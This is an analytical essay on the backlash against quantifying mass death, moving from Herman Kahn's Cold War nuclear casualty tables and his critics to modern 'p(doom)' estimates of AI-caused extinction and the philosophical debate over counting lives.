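# The Backlash against Putting Numbers on Mass Death, from Nuclear Casualty Tables to AI Extinction Odds

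## Four kinds of number about mass death

Since the early Cold War, people who study catastrophes have published figures for millions or billions of deaths, and others have attacked them for it. Nuclear strategists were the first to publish such figures. Philosophers concerned with the far future and researchers who build artificial intelligence have since done the same, and the objections have changed little.

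Herman Kahn was a strategist at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the US Air Force. In *On Thermonuclear War* (1960), he tabulated tens of millions of dead. In the outcry that followed, one critic demanded to know whether Kahn really existed, The New York Review of Books recalled in 1965. Evan Hubinger leads alignment science, the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend, at the AI company Anthropic. In September 2026 he put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10%, according to The News International's *Anthropic researchers warn 'AI could kill all humans'* (2026). Nobody has a scientific way to determine such odds, according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all*.

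### Deaths, odds, expected deaths and thresholds

A casualty estimate is the number of people expected to die if a stated event happens. If a planner estimates that a certain nuclear war would kill 40 million people, the figure measures how bad the war would be but not how likely it is. The figure also depends on the planner's assumptions. In 1976 US civil defence officials simulated an attack with 1,444 weapons and projected that between 85 and 125 million Americans would die, out of a population of about 218 million. For years afterwards people quoted an 80% survival rate from the same exercise as a finding, although its designers had put that rate in as a starting assumption.

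A probability measures how likely the war is, but not how many people would die in it. It also means little without a stated period. If the chance of the war starting is 1% every year, the chance of at least one such war in ten years is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 9.6%. Over a century, it is about 63%.

An expected value multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results. For the war in a single year that is:

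0.01 × 40,000,000 + 0.99 × 0 = 400,000 deaths

With that figure, a government can compare the war with a disease that kills 400,000 people every year and decide whether to spend its next billion dollars on preventing the war or fighting the disease. But in any given year the war will kill either no one or 40 million people, and a country that loses 40 million people at once also loses hospitals, harvests and perhaps its government, all of which would survive the disease. Multiplying the deaths by the yearly chance of war hides that difference. It also carries over any error in full, so a planner who is wrong by a factor of ten about the yearly chance is wrong by a factor of ten about the expected toll, however carefully anyone estimated the 40 million.

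A casualty threshold is a number of deaths at which a rule, duty or power takes effect. Imagine a law that obliges a government to prepare for any danger with a death toll of at least a million. If officials apply the law to the casualty estimate, the war's 40 million deaths are forty times the threshold. If they apply it to expected deaths per year, the war falls short and they may do nothing. If they apply it to expected deaths per decade (9.6% of 40 million, or about 3.8 million), they must act. A threshold settles when someone must act, provided its drafters specify what to count and over what period. It ignores differences of degree, so a danger that would kill a million people triggers the same duty as one that would kill everybody, while one that would kill 999,999 triggers none.

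The same steps apply to Hubinger's statement. The casualty estimate is everyone alive, about 8 billion people. If the probability is exactly 10% over ten years, the expected toll is 800 million.

| Kind of number | Question | The war, over ten years | AI extinction, over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Casualty estimate | How many die if it happens? | 40 million | about 8 billion |
| Probability | How likely is it? | 9.6% | 10% |
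| Expected value | How much does it weigh beside other dangers? | 3.8 million deaths | 800 million deaths |
| Casualty threshold (1 million expected deaths) | Must someone act? | Yes | Yes |

Over the decade, the two probabilities are almost equal, so nearly the whole gap between 3.8 million and 800 million comes from the number of people at risk. The 1% covers one year and the 10% covers ten, so it is wrong to conclude from them that AI extinction is ten times as likely as the war. Because the world's population is so large, even a sceptic who gives extinction one chance in ten thousand over the decade arrives at 800,000 expected deaths. The 800 million counts only people already born. Longtermists, who hold that improving the far future is a key moral priority of our time, would add the people who might have lived later, which would make the total much larger.

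### Frequencies and credences

The 1% and the 10% resemble the probabilities an insurer uses, but they are not calculated from counts of past cases. Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong*, an essay against AI extinction odds, begins with a number that was. In 1662 John Graunt, a London merchant, found from parish death records that roughly 36 of every 100 children born in the city died before their sixth birthday. He calculated this probability by dividing the number of early deaths by the total number of cases. Anyone who doubted the result could redo the calculation from the same records and use the next year's deaths to check whether it still held.

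A credence is the strength of someone's belief, expressed as a probability. A person's credences mainly have to be coherent. Someone who gives human extinction a 10% chance must give survival 90%, and cannot think extinction by an engineered virus more likely than extinction from all causes combined. One person can put extinction at 1% and another at 95%, and both can be coherent. Human extinction has never happened, so there are no past cases to count, and Cosmos Institute is right that every published probability of it is a credence. Geoffrey Hinton, the neural network pioneer, puts the probability between 10% and 20%, but told CNN, in remarks quoted by Axios, that anyone who offers such a number is "really just making a wild guess".

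The 1% for the war is a credence too, though a count can inform it. Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945, so the observed frequency over 81 years is zero, but hardly anyone believes the true risk is zero. Laplace's rule of succession, a formula for events with a short or empty record, adds one imaginary year with a war and one without, which gives 1 in 83, or about 1.2% a year. Statisticians who prefer to add half an imaginary year of each get 0.6%. The starting assumption alone therefore changes the estimate by a factor of two.

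People can test some credences by checking what happened. A superforecaster, a person with a proven record of accurate probability forecasts, might give a 17% chance to each of hundreds of events, and about 17% of them happen. That record is a reason to trust the forecaster on short-range questions, but a much weaker reason to trust a single forecast about something without precedent.

A more basic puzzle is what a 10% credence in extinction means. Philosophers and economists usually explain a credence through betting: a person who gives an event a 10% chance will pay up to ten cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if it happens. *How to define p(doom) and why it matters*, a post on a discussion forum, points out that this explanation fails for extinction because nobody would be left to collect, so the ticket is worthless whatever its owner believes. Scoring forecasters on their accuracy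 has a similar problem, because a forecaster who always gives extinction a 0% chance will have the best score whenever anyone is left to check.

The post instead offers a thought experiment in which a genie proposes to settle the fate of the world by spinning a wheel that dooms it with probability *p* and saves it otherwise. Everyone refuses at *p* = 1, and everyone who sees any danger accepts at *p* = 0. The value of *p* at which a person switches from accepting to refusing is that person's credence in doom. Someone who would spin at 9% and decline at 11% puts the probability of doom at about 10%.

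This gives the number a meaning without bets or past cases, but it assumes that the person cares only about the outcome. Someone who would never personally gamble with everyone's life would refuse the wheel at 9% even if they believed the danger without it was 10%. The wheel also can't show whether that belief is well founded.

A credence also needs a precisely defined event. *Stop talking about p(doom)* lists several that people confuse, including that AI kills us within 5 to 10 years, that it does so within 80 to 200 years, and that it does so shortly after someone builds artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine as capable as people at all kinds of tasks. The last of these is conditional on AGI being built. If a person gives AGI a 40% chance of arriving this century, thinks it would then kill everyone with a probability of 25%, and sees no danger from AI without it, the overall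 chance is 0.4 × 0.25, or 10%. That person could honestly answer either 25% or 10%, depending on whether they assume AGI is built.

Press coverage of Hubinger shifts between kinds of claim in the same way. The News International opened with an unconditional chance over the next decade. Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’*, made the chance conditional on a lack of proper safeguards and added that Hubinger considered current risks low. A reader could accept the conditional claim and reject the unconditional one.

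### Where "megadeath" and "p(doom)" came from

A megadeath is one million deaths. The word comes from nuclear war planning in the 1950s, when planners already measured explosions in megatons. Popular accounts often credit Kahn with inventing it, including Farsight's *The Eccentric World of Herman Kahn*. But *On Thermonuclear War* gives deaths in millions and never uses the word. In a 1982 interview, Kahn said he knew no analyst who used it, and that peace campaigners used it and wrongly assumed that analysts did too. Kahn had an interest in saying so, and the interview is weak evidence of how analysts talked thirty years earlier.

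Critics took up the word "megadeath." Marcus Raskin, a former White House aide, published "The Megadeath Intellectuals" in 1963. In Stanley Kubrick's 1964 film *Dr. Strangelove*, a general holds a folder of targets measured in megadeaths. In 1965, The New York Review of Books described the popular image of Kahn as a man "plotting 'megadeaths'" on computers deep inside the Pentagon.

P(doom) is now shorthand for a person's estimate of the probability that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. The notation comes from probability theory, where P(*x*) means the probability of *x*. The earliest known user was a sceptic, the programmer Tim Tyler. In a May 2009 comment on the forum LessWrong, Tyler asked why people had overestimated p(doom) so consistently, and suggested that frightening people was good marketing. Tyler used the expression again in 2010 to warn against taking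 estimates of doom from an organisation that wanted donations to prevent it.

The next known use was in late 2021, when the AI researcher Rohin Shah used the term in a published discussion. It is unknown whether Shah got it from Tyler, heard it in private conversation or came up with it himself. The term came into general use in 2023, after OpenAI released GPT-4 and, as Cosmos Institute notes, researchers signed an open letter about the threat from AI. By then, people who feared AI were using it without irony to describe their own beliefs.

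### Three claims, and what a speaker does with a number

Critics of the strategists used "megadeath" to reproach people who seemed too calm, and Tyler used "p(doom)" to reproach people who seemed too alarmed. Most of what critics and defenders have argued since comes down to three claims:

1. Callousness: a person who puts a figure on mass death thereby shows indifference to the people who would die.
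2. Seriousness: a figure for mass death conveys the gravity of the danger better than words without a figure would.
3. Spurious precision: the figures that people give for mass death are more exact than the evidence for them allows.

The callousness claim is about the speaker's state of mind, the seriousness claim is about the effect on an audience, and the charge of spurious precision is about evidence. All three could be true of the same figure, but a speaker's callousness or compassion doesn't determine whether the figure is accurate.

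The third claim has the most support among people who work on AI risk. The Spectator's *The AI apocalypse is the least of our worries* calls p(doom) a "pseudo-scientific manner" of expressing a belief. The AI safety researcher Neel Nanda declined to give an interviewer a number. In a reply reproduced in *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”*, he objected that asking for off-the-cuff figures "falsely implies that they matter more than they do". The charge fits some figures better than others. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who works on AI safety, has put the odds of doom at 99.99%, which implies that he can distinguish a one in ten thousand chance of survival from one in a thousand. Hubinger's "more than 10%" is a much weaker claim because it only sets a minimum, but Maxwell's headline dropped the "more than" and presented it as an exact estimate.

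The fairness of the three claims also depends on how the speaker uses the number. Graunt was estimating, so he was trying to get the figure right, and the proper complaint against an estimate is that it is wrong or unsupported. A funder choosing between malaria and AI safety is comparing causes. Cosmos Institute describes how Open Philanthropy, a large charitable funder, used subjective probabilities to weigh AI risk against global health, biosecurity and farm animal welfare. It objects that people defend such numbers as rough heuristics and then feed them into calculations that move hundreds of millions of dollars. The objection is reasonable against someone who compares causes using a number fit only for rough estimates, but weaker against someone who only offers the number as a guess.

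Warning with a number means stating it so that people will act to make it smaller. A speaker who says "more than 10%" as a warning wants the listener to find 10% intolerable. Accepting a number means declaring that one could bear it, and the same kind of figure can then sound monstrous. The biographical article *Herman Kahn* reports that Kahn asked a lecture audience whether 180 million dead would be too many to accept in order to punish the Soviet Union.

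An essay quoted in *Herman Kahn and the Bomb* (2014) explains why Kahn talked like this. A country deters an attack by threatening nuclear war. If the enemy believes that the country would never tolerate, say, twenty million deaths among its own citizens, it can treat the threat as a bluff. On this reasoning, a strategist who wants nobody to die has to announce that twenty million deaths would be bearable, and people who hear only the announcement have some reason to be frightened.

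## Herman Kahn's casualty tables and the outrage of 1961

A government that claims it could bear twenty million deaths needs a reason to think the country would still function afterwards, and Kahn thought he could supply one. In 1957 and 1958 he and his colleagues at RAND studied how the United States might protect its people in a nuclear war and how quickly the survivors could rebuild. He lectured on the results at Princeton in 1959 and turned the lectures into *On Thermonuclear War*. The book sold 30,000 copies, according to *Herman Kahn*, John Wohlstetter's collection of extracts from Kahn's work.

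Most people at the time, including experts, expected a nuclear war to end civilisation. Kahn encountered this belief when he testified to a congressional subcommittee in June 1959. According to the transcript, the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy's *Biological and Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (1959), Senator Anderson told him about an able scientist who wanted to hide one plane and one bomb in a cavern, wait three days after the war began, and then go looking for the last person alive. Kahn replied, "It is not like that at all, so far as we can tell."

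### How the RAND team reached its figures

About 20 people worked on the RAND study, for an average of four months each. They divided the United States into an "A country", the 50 to 100 largest cities, and a "B country" of smaller cities, towns and farmland. They then asked what the B country could do by itself if an attack completely destroyed the A country. The B country had well over 100 million people and a great deal of wealth, and the team calculated that it could probably survive and rebuild the A country in about ten years.

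Kahn's casualty estimates depended on the government's preparations as well as the enemy's weapons, because city residents might be at home, in shelters or already evacuated to the countryside when the bombs fell. He expected that during the 1960s a moderate civil defence programme, combined with reasonable military defences, would protect about half the population with high confidence, another quarter with medium confidence and the last quarter with low confidence. Inexpensive measures might save between 20 and 50 million lives.

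The team estimated how long survivors would have to shelter from radiation, how they would patch up what was left and how fast production would return. Kahn thought the economy could reach half its prewar level within a year and recover completely in 5 to 15 years.

He was frank about how weak these estimates were. "We have no faith in that calculation," he told the subcommittee about the ten-year figure. Nobody knew how to do such a calculation, and his team couldn't tell whether the answer was too optimistic or too pessimistic. He was more confident about the attack the subcommittee had chosen to examine. *Effect Of Atomic Warfare*, a news report from that month, describes it as 260 weapons on 224 American targets. Kahn thought more than half of the country's wealth and much more than half of its people would survive it.

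RAND's *Report on a Study of Non-Military Defense* (1958) gave two reasons for this work. Civil defence might allow the United States to survive as a nation and give the government more freedom of action in foreign policy. In *Some Specific Suggestions for Achieving Early Non-Military Defense Capabilities*, Kahn (1958) proposed a programme costing around $500 million. In a footnote to his testimony, he described its dollar figures as "quantitative expressions of intuitive judgments". He was ready to defend them as a taxpayer, but conceded as an analyst that the documentation was incomplete.

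### Tragic but distinguishable

The most notorious page of *On Thermonuclear War* contains a short table of "tragic but distinguishable postwar states". Kahn listed only the deaths and the years of economic recovery. The right-hand column below, added here, shows the deaths as a share of the 1960 US population of about 180 million.

| Dead | Years to economic recovery | Share of the population |
|---|---|---|
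| 2 million | 1 | 1% |
| 5 million | 2 | 3% |
| 10 million | 5 | 6% |
| 20 million | 10 | 11% |
| 40 million | 20 | 22% |
| 80 million | 50 | 44% |
| 160 million | 100 | 89% |

The word "distinguishable" is important because someone who thinks every nuclear war is equally the end of the world has no reason to spend money on reducing a war's dead from 40 million to 20 million. Kahn thought saving 20 million lives was an excellent reason. Wohlstetter's extracts show that he believed the public had found it difficult to tell 2 million deaths from 100 million in the early 1950s, but could do so by the end of the decade.

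Kahn added to the table the question of whether the survivors would envy the dead. He meant it to test whether the differences between the rows mattered, because a smaller death toll would be little comfort if life after the war would be unbearable in every case. He concluded that they would not, at least in the wars he considered likely in the near future. He expected far more tragedy than before the war, but thought most survivors and their descendants could still have "normal and happy lives". In his testimony, he told the subcommittee more bluntly that if a war did nothing except kill a third of the population, the other two-thirds would not commit suicide, but would bury their dead, mourn, and carry on.

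History supports Kahn on the narrow point that survivors would be willing to go on living. The Black Death killed at least a third of Europe's people, and the rest carried on. But that willingness is no evidence that survivors of a nuclear war could restore an industrial economy in twenty or fifty years.

### Birth defects and contaminated food

Kahn applied the same reasoning to genetic damage from radiation. He noted that about 4% of children were already born with serious defects. A war might add another 1%, and he suggested that American leaders might accept that risk if the alternative was giving up Europe to the Soviet Union. The United States then had a little over 4 million births a year, so an extra 1% would have meant about 40,000 more disabled children a year. Describing this as an increase of a quarter over the existing rate makes it sound much more bearable.

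A woman at one of Kahn's lectures protested that she did not want to live in his world, where 1% of children were born defective. Kahn replied that it wasn't his world, and that she had a real problem because the figure was already 4%. He was right about the rate, but she was presumably objecting to a government choosing to add to it, and his reply didn't address that.

He also thought the spread of damage over time mattered. Carbon-14 from the bombs would cause genetic harm for 10,000 years, which he called a horrible thing to think of, but he counted it as a mercy that the harm would fall mostly on people not yet born. If the same harm arrived within 20 years, he told the subcommittee, a country would be much less willing to face war, and after a really big war that one generation could not survive the dose.

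His plan for food dealt with strontium-90, a radioactive substance in fallout that the body absorbs like calcium and stores in bone. The problem was that uncontaminated food would be scarce, and Kahn's solution was to grade it:

- A food would go only to children and pregnant women.
- B food, about ten times as contaminated, would be expensive but available to everybody.
- C food, ten times worse again, would be cheap and available to everybody.
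- D food, another ten times worse, would go only to people over 40 or 50.

Bone cancer takes 20 to 30 years to develop, so people who ate D food would probably die of something else first. Kahn estimated that the strontium in C food would give the bones about 20 roentgens (a unit of radiation exposure) a year and shorten life by less than a year on average. *Herman Kahn in fact and fiction* (2011), a blog post sympathetic to Kahn, reproduces the scheme from page 67 of his book.

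Rationing like this would reduce the number of cancers, since it gives the cleanest food to the people whom strontium harms most. Given the contamination, it is hard to see what a humane critic would prefer. The estimate of the contamination is weaker than the argument for rationing. "We were just lucky, so to speak," Kahn admitted. Without data from weapons tests, he said, scientists would have overestimated the strontium reaching human bones by about ten times. Adding a safety factor of ten would have made the predicted problem a hundred times too large, and the discussion would have been about abandoning agriculture.

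### How many deaths for an alliance?

Kahn also wanted to know how many American deaths would stop the United States from honouring its promise to defend Europe. When he asked a lecture audience about 180 million dead, the entire US population, almost everybody agreed that this was too many. He then asked how many deaths they would accept. After about fifteen minutes of discussion, he reported in *On Thermonuclear War*, Americans usually named a figure between 10 million and 60 million, a third of the population, and more often towards the top of that range.

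Europeans guessed that Americans would accept far fewer deaths, between 2 and 20 million. Kahn thought this difference was dangerous. He called deterring a direct attack on the United States Type I deterrence, and deterring some other extreme provocation, such as an invasion of Western Europe, Type II. In Type I, the Soviets consider how badly they would suffer if they struck first and the Americans hit back with their surviving forces. In Type II, they consider whether the Americans would start a nuclear war knowing that the Soviets would hit back. If the Soviets share the Europeans' low guesses, they can treat the American promise to defend Europe as a bluff.

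The exercise shows why a strategist would want such a number, but it is poor evidence of what Americans thought. Kahn did not say how many people he had asked or how he had chosen them, and they were answering in conversation with a forceful lecturer who had first suggested a figure of 180 million. Burr (2023) describes how Robert McNamara, who had real responsibility for the decision as Secretary of Defense, explained to President Kennedy in 1962 why he had rejected Air Force proposals for a first-strike capability. The Soviet missiles that survived such a strike could still kill roughly 50 million Americans, and McNamara did not regard this as an "acceptable" level of damage, though many in Kahn's audiences apparently did.

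### What the critics attacked

James Newman, a mathematician and an editor of *Scientific American*, reviewed Kahn's book there in March 1961 and asked whether there really was a Herman Kahn. The Washington Examiner's *Nuclear Philosopher* (2005) quotes Newman as writing that nobody could think like this and calling the book "a moral tract on mass murder". He also accused Kahn of "bloodthirsty irrationality", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Great Deterrent Dialogue* (1963).

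Much of the offence came from Kahn's tone. Time magazine complained that he discussed a machine for ending all human life "as calmly as if it were a bug killer". The New York Review of Books recalled a passage in which a survivor starts vomiting and a companion tells him to pull himself together and get back to work, because he has received a dose of only ten roentgens. Kahn was making a sensible point, that people should carry radiation meters so that they could tell real radiation sickness from fear, but he wrote it as a joke. He joked like this constantly. Sharon Ghamari-Tabrizi, whose history *The Worlds of Herman Kahn* appeared in 2005, thinks he was the only nuclear strategist who could have earned a living as a stand-up comedian. One critic quoted in The American Conservative was charmed by his "jazzy style", but others, understandably, were not.

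Kahn's style is weak evidence about his feelings, though. He also told Congress that a nuclear war would be "in some ways an unprecedented catastrophe" and asked for money to save tens of millions of people from it. The New York Review judged in 1965 that he had seemed callous when he was probably only trying to be unemotional, and that seems about right. Philosophers have a more general argument that it is wrong to do sums with lives at all, but it applies whatever the author's tone.

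Other critics focused more on the purpose of Kahn's numbers than on his feelings. *And Where Will I Get A Malted?*, a review in the left-wing quarterly *Dissent*, opened with a comic tale about a man who has slept through seven big fires and is still asleep when rescuers carry him out of an eighth. *A Tract For Our Times*, also in *Dissent*, warned that the world was nearing a point where not even Kahn could find "statistical consolation". In "The Megadeath Intellectuals", Marcus Raskin argued that the strategists' main function was to justify and enlarge the institutions that employed them.

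These critics had a point that Newman missed. RAND itself said civil defence was meant both to save lives and to let the United States act more boldly abroad. A reader could support the first aim and still be alarmed by the second. Another objection, that planning for a nuclear war makes one more likely, would apply even if every figure in the book were correct.

The attack on Kahn's method was the most damaging. New Left Review's reviewer accepted that civil defence could reduce deaths, noting that a nuclear war on earth would have a very low casualty rate if everyone moved to the moon, but objected that Kahn had substantiated few of his conclusions. Kahn compared his simplified models to those of physicists, who pick out the interesting features of a real situation and calculate with them. But physicists can check their models against experiments, which nobody could do for a nuclear war.

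Anatol Rapoport, a mathematician who worked on game theory, made a related argument in *Strategy and Conscience* (1964). He thought strategists borrowed the prestige of decision theory without meeting its conditions. They had no past nuclear wars from which to estimate a probability, and no calculation could determine how many lives West Berlin was worth, because the analyst had to choose that value as an input. In *Deadly Logic* (1966), the political scientist Philip Green objected that Kahn's claim of recovery assumed a functioning society of cooperative survivors, and that the technical presentation made this political assumption look like a scientific result.

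Ghamari-Tabrizi's history helps explain how the method arose, which she calls "the intuitive science of thermonuclear war" in her subtitle. No two nuclear powers had ever fought, so the strategists relied on simulations, imagined scenarios and their own judgement in place of experience. Christianity Today notes in its review that she distrusts what she calls "the sciences underwriting war".

The book also had admirers. In February 1961, the Harvard Crimson praised Kahn for the kind of detail that others found grotesque. Many writers on strategy spoke vaguely of putting forces on alert, but Kahn listed what that involved, down to how many planes would be in the air. The reviewer also predicted that almost anyone who finished the book would be furious, and that the target of their anger would depend on their existing views.

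Some opponents of nuclear weapons liked Kahn's *On Thermonuclear War*, because they took the casualty figures that horrified Newman as a reason to get rid of the weapons. The pacifists Bertrand Russell and A. J. Muste praised it as a strong case for disarmament. Norman Podhoretz, the editor of *Commentary*, wrote that he would recommend Kahn before any nuclear pacifist to convince a sceptic that there was no safety in the balance of terror, according to Reason's *On Herman Kahn* (2005). The physicist Ralph Lapp even counted Kahn among the supporters of disarmament.

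### Kahn's replies

Kahn anticipated one objection in the preface to *On Thermonuclear War*. He agreed that people were right to be suspicious of calculations, but denied that arguments without numbers were any less misleading. He also argued that numbers were the only accurate way to communicate even an intuition. If one strategist says that a war would be "terrible" and another says "catastrophic", nobody can tell whether they disagree, but estimates of 5 million and 50 million dead would make the disagreement clear. Kahn conceded that figures might give "an appearance of great certainty" and said that he had sprinkled the text with "could", "might" and "about" to prevent this.

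This is a good defence of using numbers to show what one believes, but it doesn't make the beliefs better founded. People also easily drop words like "about" when they repeat the numbers. Few of those who have since reproduced Kahn's table have included his warnings.

In a 1960 magazine article, Kahn told readers who were distressed by any talk of fighting a nuclear war that he sympathised, but that their attitude was "close to irresponsible". He argued that deterrence could fail, and that a country that had refused to consider what came next would have no way to limit the damage.

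After Newman's review, Kahn wrote to Dennis Flanagan, the editor of *Scientific American*, and offered an article called "Thinking About the Unthinkable". Flanagan turned it down. He saw little point in thinking about the unthinkable and preferred to think about how to prevent nuclear war. Kahn used the title for his next book, published in 1962, which opens with a defence of thinking about nuclear war.

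In that defence, Kahn mainly drew a comparison with forced prostitution in Victorian England, which he argued lasted as long as it did partly because respectable people could not discuss it. Refusing to discuss nuclear war likewise does not reduce the danger. Flanagan's position is open to this reply, because preventing a war involves knowing how one might start and what each government expects to lose in it. But the comparison fits Kahn's own aims less well, because Victorian reformers discussed prostitution in order to abolish it, while he wanted the United States to be able to threaten nuclear war as well as avoid it.

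When critics complained about the icy rationality of RAND and similar organisations, Kahn was tempted to ask whether they would prefer "a warm, human error". This is a strong answer to Newman, because a planner's distress over a bad estimate doesn't reduce the number of people it kills. But it doesn't answer Rapoport and Green, who objected that Kahn's cold calculations were themselves likely to be wrong.

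Kahn's second book, *Thinking About the Unthinkable*, won over some of the people the first had offended. Kirkus Reviews suggested that it might change honest minds on the fringes of the movement against nuclear weapons. The New York Review said that Kahn had learned the difference between shaking readers out of their apathy and merely shocking them.

### What *Dr. Strangelove* borrowed

Stanley Kubrick read widely in nuclear strategy before making *Dr. Strangelove* (1964), and he borrowed a good deal from Kahn. When a rogue American general sends bombers towards the Soviet Union, another general, Buck Turgidson, advises the president to attack with everything else. Turgidson says the president must choose between two "regrettable, but nevertheless distinguishable" postwar environments, one with 20 million Americans dead and one with 150 million. These nearly match two rows of Kahn's table.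 Later the president asks whether the survivors would envy the dead. Dr Strangelove, a former Nazi scientist who has commissioned a study from the "Bland Corporation", assures him that they would not.

Kahn had presented the table chiefly as an argument for civil defence, but Turgidson uses it to argue for attacking first. This is unfair to Kahn, though not absurdly so, because Type II deterrence works only if the enemy believes the United States might strike first, and Kahn wanted that threat to be credible.

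The film's Doomsday Machine, which automatically destroys all life if anyone attacks the Soviet Union, also comes from *On Thermonuclear War*. Kahn had imagined such a device to test ideas about deterrence. He wanted a deterrent to be frightening, inexorable, persuasive, cheap, safe from accidents and controllable. The machine meets the first few criteria very well, but nobody can control it once it has started, and a single mistake would kill everyone. He offered it as a warning to people who wanted to rely on the threat of mutual annihilation. In the film, the Soviets keep their machine secret, so it can't deter anyone, and it goes off.

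Viewers of *Dr Strangelove* generally remembered that someone had proposed a Doomsday Machine but forgot that Kahn had argued against it. Kahn became known as Dr Strangelove, which greatly annoyed him, according to Times Higher Education's *Prophet of doom who saw hell on earth*.

### Where the recovery times came from

The recovery times in Kahn's table are 1, 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100 years, a common sequence of round numbers. Each row works out to about one year of recovery for every two million deaths, with slightly more in the last two rows. A detailed model of a wrecked economy would be unlikely to produce such a regular pattern. Kahn was illustrating that worse wars have longer consequences, and the numbers are best understood as round guesses.

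Kahn's recovery times are plausible. Suppose output falls in proportion to deaths. If 20 million out of 180 million people die, the economy shrinks by a ninth, and growth of 1.2% a year restores it in ten years. By the same calculation, the required growth rate is between 1.1% and 1.4% for every row of his table up to 80 million dead, and 2.2% for the last row. The American economy has usually grown faster than that, so Kahn's times would be fairly cautious if the survivors could organise themselves roughly as they did before.

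But a war can destroy much of a country's output without killing many people, if the government evacuates the cities before the bombs fall. Evacuation was one of Kahn's main proposals. He estimated that the country would need about ten years to rebuild its largest cities if it had evacuated them first, and that such a war might kill very few people. His table pairs a ten-year recovery with 20 million dead, so it doesn't fit a war in which the cities are evacuated.

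Whether a country recovers also depends on how recovery is defined. Kahn predicted that output per person would probably not fall below 1930s levels, except perhaps in the first year. But if a war kills a third of the people and destroys a third of production, output per person does not change, so by that measure the country has nothing to recover from.

The largest assumption was that people would cooperate. Kahn told the subcommittee that a senior official at the Atomic Energy Commission had asked him what the price difference between B and C food would be. Kahn guessed 5 or 10 cents a quart. The official thought it would have to be at least $50, because people would be desperate to avoid the more contaminated food. Kahn admitted that if the official was right, the country would not recover quickly, because survivors would put their effort into finding clean food instead of rebuilding.

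The same difficulty affects everything else that people do together. Atomic Archive's extract from *The Effects of Nuclear War*, a 1979 study for the US Congress, describes problems of organisation as the most serious. People will not leave home to work if looters may empty the house. They also need payment they can trust, and barter is a very inefficient substitute. A government strong enough to solve both problems might not exist after the war.

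Kahn rejected the argument that a society, like a body, dies when it loses a vital organ. He pointed out that before the First World War, many experts had expected countries cut off from international trade to collapse, and that this had not happened. He also cited the Soviet Union, which lost about 10% of its people and a third of its wealth in the Second World War and had recovered by 1951. That six-year recovery was faster than his table predicts for a country that loses a tenth of its people.

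The Soviet case is the best evidence Kahn had. It shows that a modern state can survive losses on the scale of the middle rows of his table. But those losses came over four years, the government kept working throughout, and the army ended the war larger and stronger than it had begun. A nuclear attack would do comparable damage in days and might destroy the government as well. There was no precedent for 80 or 160 million dead.

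### What the calculations left out

Kahn's team studied each effect of the war separately. They considered what would happen if the country suffered only from fallout, lost only its largest cities, or lost only a third of its people, and concluded that it could cope in each case. Kahn told the subcommittee that the effect of all of these at once was a very important question that the team had "never even looked at". He believed moderately strongly that the combination would not be decisive in an attack of the size the subcommittee was considering, but he was certain that it would matter a great deal in a larger one.

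This gap is serious because the dangers make one another worse. A survivor of the fallout may still starve if the railway that would have brought food ran through a destroyed city. Kahn had also pointed out that his team's calculations were more likely to understate the damage than overstate it, because they left out any effect the team had overlooked.

Mass fire is the best-documented example. Frank Shelton, the technical director of the Pentagon's atomic support agency, testified at the same hearings that a 10-megaton bomb would flatten brick apartment houses within 7 miles, an area of about 150 square miles. On a clear day it would ignite kindling and blister bare skin out to 25 miles, an area of about 2,000 square miles. Shelton warned that scattered fires could merge into a firestorm, in which the heat draws in air from all sides, like the one that lasted about six hours at Hiroshima.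 He thought people had become so interested in fallout that they were overlooking such effects. Kahn called the evidence on ecological damage, including large fires, "a little premature" and said it probably applied to wars five or ten years in the future.

Fire was harder to predict than blast. At the 1953 nuclear tests in Nevada, researchers exposed three miniature wooden houses to the same flash of heat. A house with decayed siding and a yard full of rubbish burned to the ground. A second, with decayed siding but a clean yard, also caught fire but took fifteen minutes to burst into flame. The third, which was well painted and had a clean yard, was only scorched. A 10-megaton bomb would produce the same heat 13 miles away, nearly twice the distance at which apartment houses would collapse. Whether the suburbs there burned would depend partly on how well people had kept up their houses and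 yards.

Lynn Eden's history *Whole World on Fire* (2004) shows that official war planners dealt with this uncertainty by leaving fire out. For decades they calculated only how much of a target the blast would destroy. Eden argues that the Air Force had always thought of bombing as destroying particular targets by blast, built its expertise around that idea, and kept calling fire unpredictable after physicists had found workable ways to predict it. The planners were estimating damage to the enemy, so her history does not show directly what went wrong at RAND. But Kahn's book relied on data from the government's weapons experiments, as the Hoover Institution points out in its defence of him, and the people who collected that data had focused mostly on effects other than fire.

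Counting deaths from fire would raise the toll of any war that hit cities, even without the effect of smoke on the climate, which nobody had yet studied. It would also weaken Kahn's case for shelters. A basement that keeps out fallout can become deadly when the city above it burns, and in the Hamburg firestorm of 1943 many people died in their shelters from heat and carbon monoxide. Evacuation would have protected people much better, if the government had enough warning to empty the cities and was willing to act on it.

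## Does counting the dead show indifference to them?

Kahn worked out how shelters and evacuation might save tens of millions of people, and James Newman called his book a tract on mass murder. Plenty of readers have shared Newman's reaction, and they could defend it with an argument:

1. Comparing death tolls treats people as interchangeable.
2. A decent person refuses to make some comparisons.
3. What people are willing to calculate shows what they are willing to do.
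4. So a person who compares death tolls is callous or dangerous.

Callous people feel too little for the victims, but that doesn't make them dangerous, in the sense of being likely to cause more deaths. A cold person can run an excellent ambulance service, for example. Kind people can also be very dangerous if they have a bad theory.

### Are people interchangeable?

Suppose you own the only supply of a drug. A man called David will die unless he takes all of it, and five other people will die unless they each take a fifth. All six are strangers to you. Most people would save the five, but in *Should the Numbers Count?* the philosopher John Taurek (1977) argued for tossing a coin, because this gives all six an even chance of living. He would still toss the coin if the choice were between David and fifty people.

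Taurek's reason is that he could find nobody for whom five deaths are a greater loss than one. Each of the five stands to lose a life, as David does, and nobody's loss grows because four others die too. If a fire threatened six equally valuable objects, he would rescue five from one room before one from another, because the five together are worth more to him. But he thought a person matters because of what the loss means to that person, and that people who add up lives treat them like the objects.

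Parfit (1978), in *Innumerate Ethics*, replied that suffering can add up across people even if no one person feels the total. A person can sensibly judge that fifty minor headaches over a lifetime are worse than one migraine. If fifty people each have one of those headaches instead, the total suffering is about the same. If suffering added up only when one person felt all of it, we could just as easily require that the person feel it all at one moment, and then years of pain would be no worse than their worst second.

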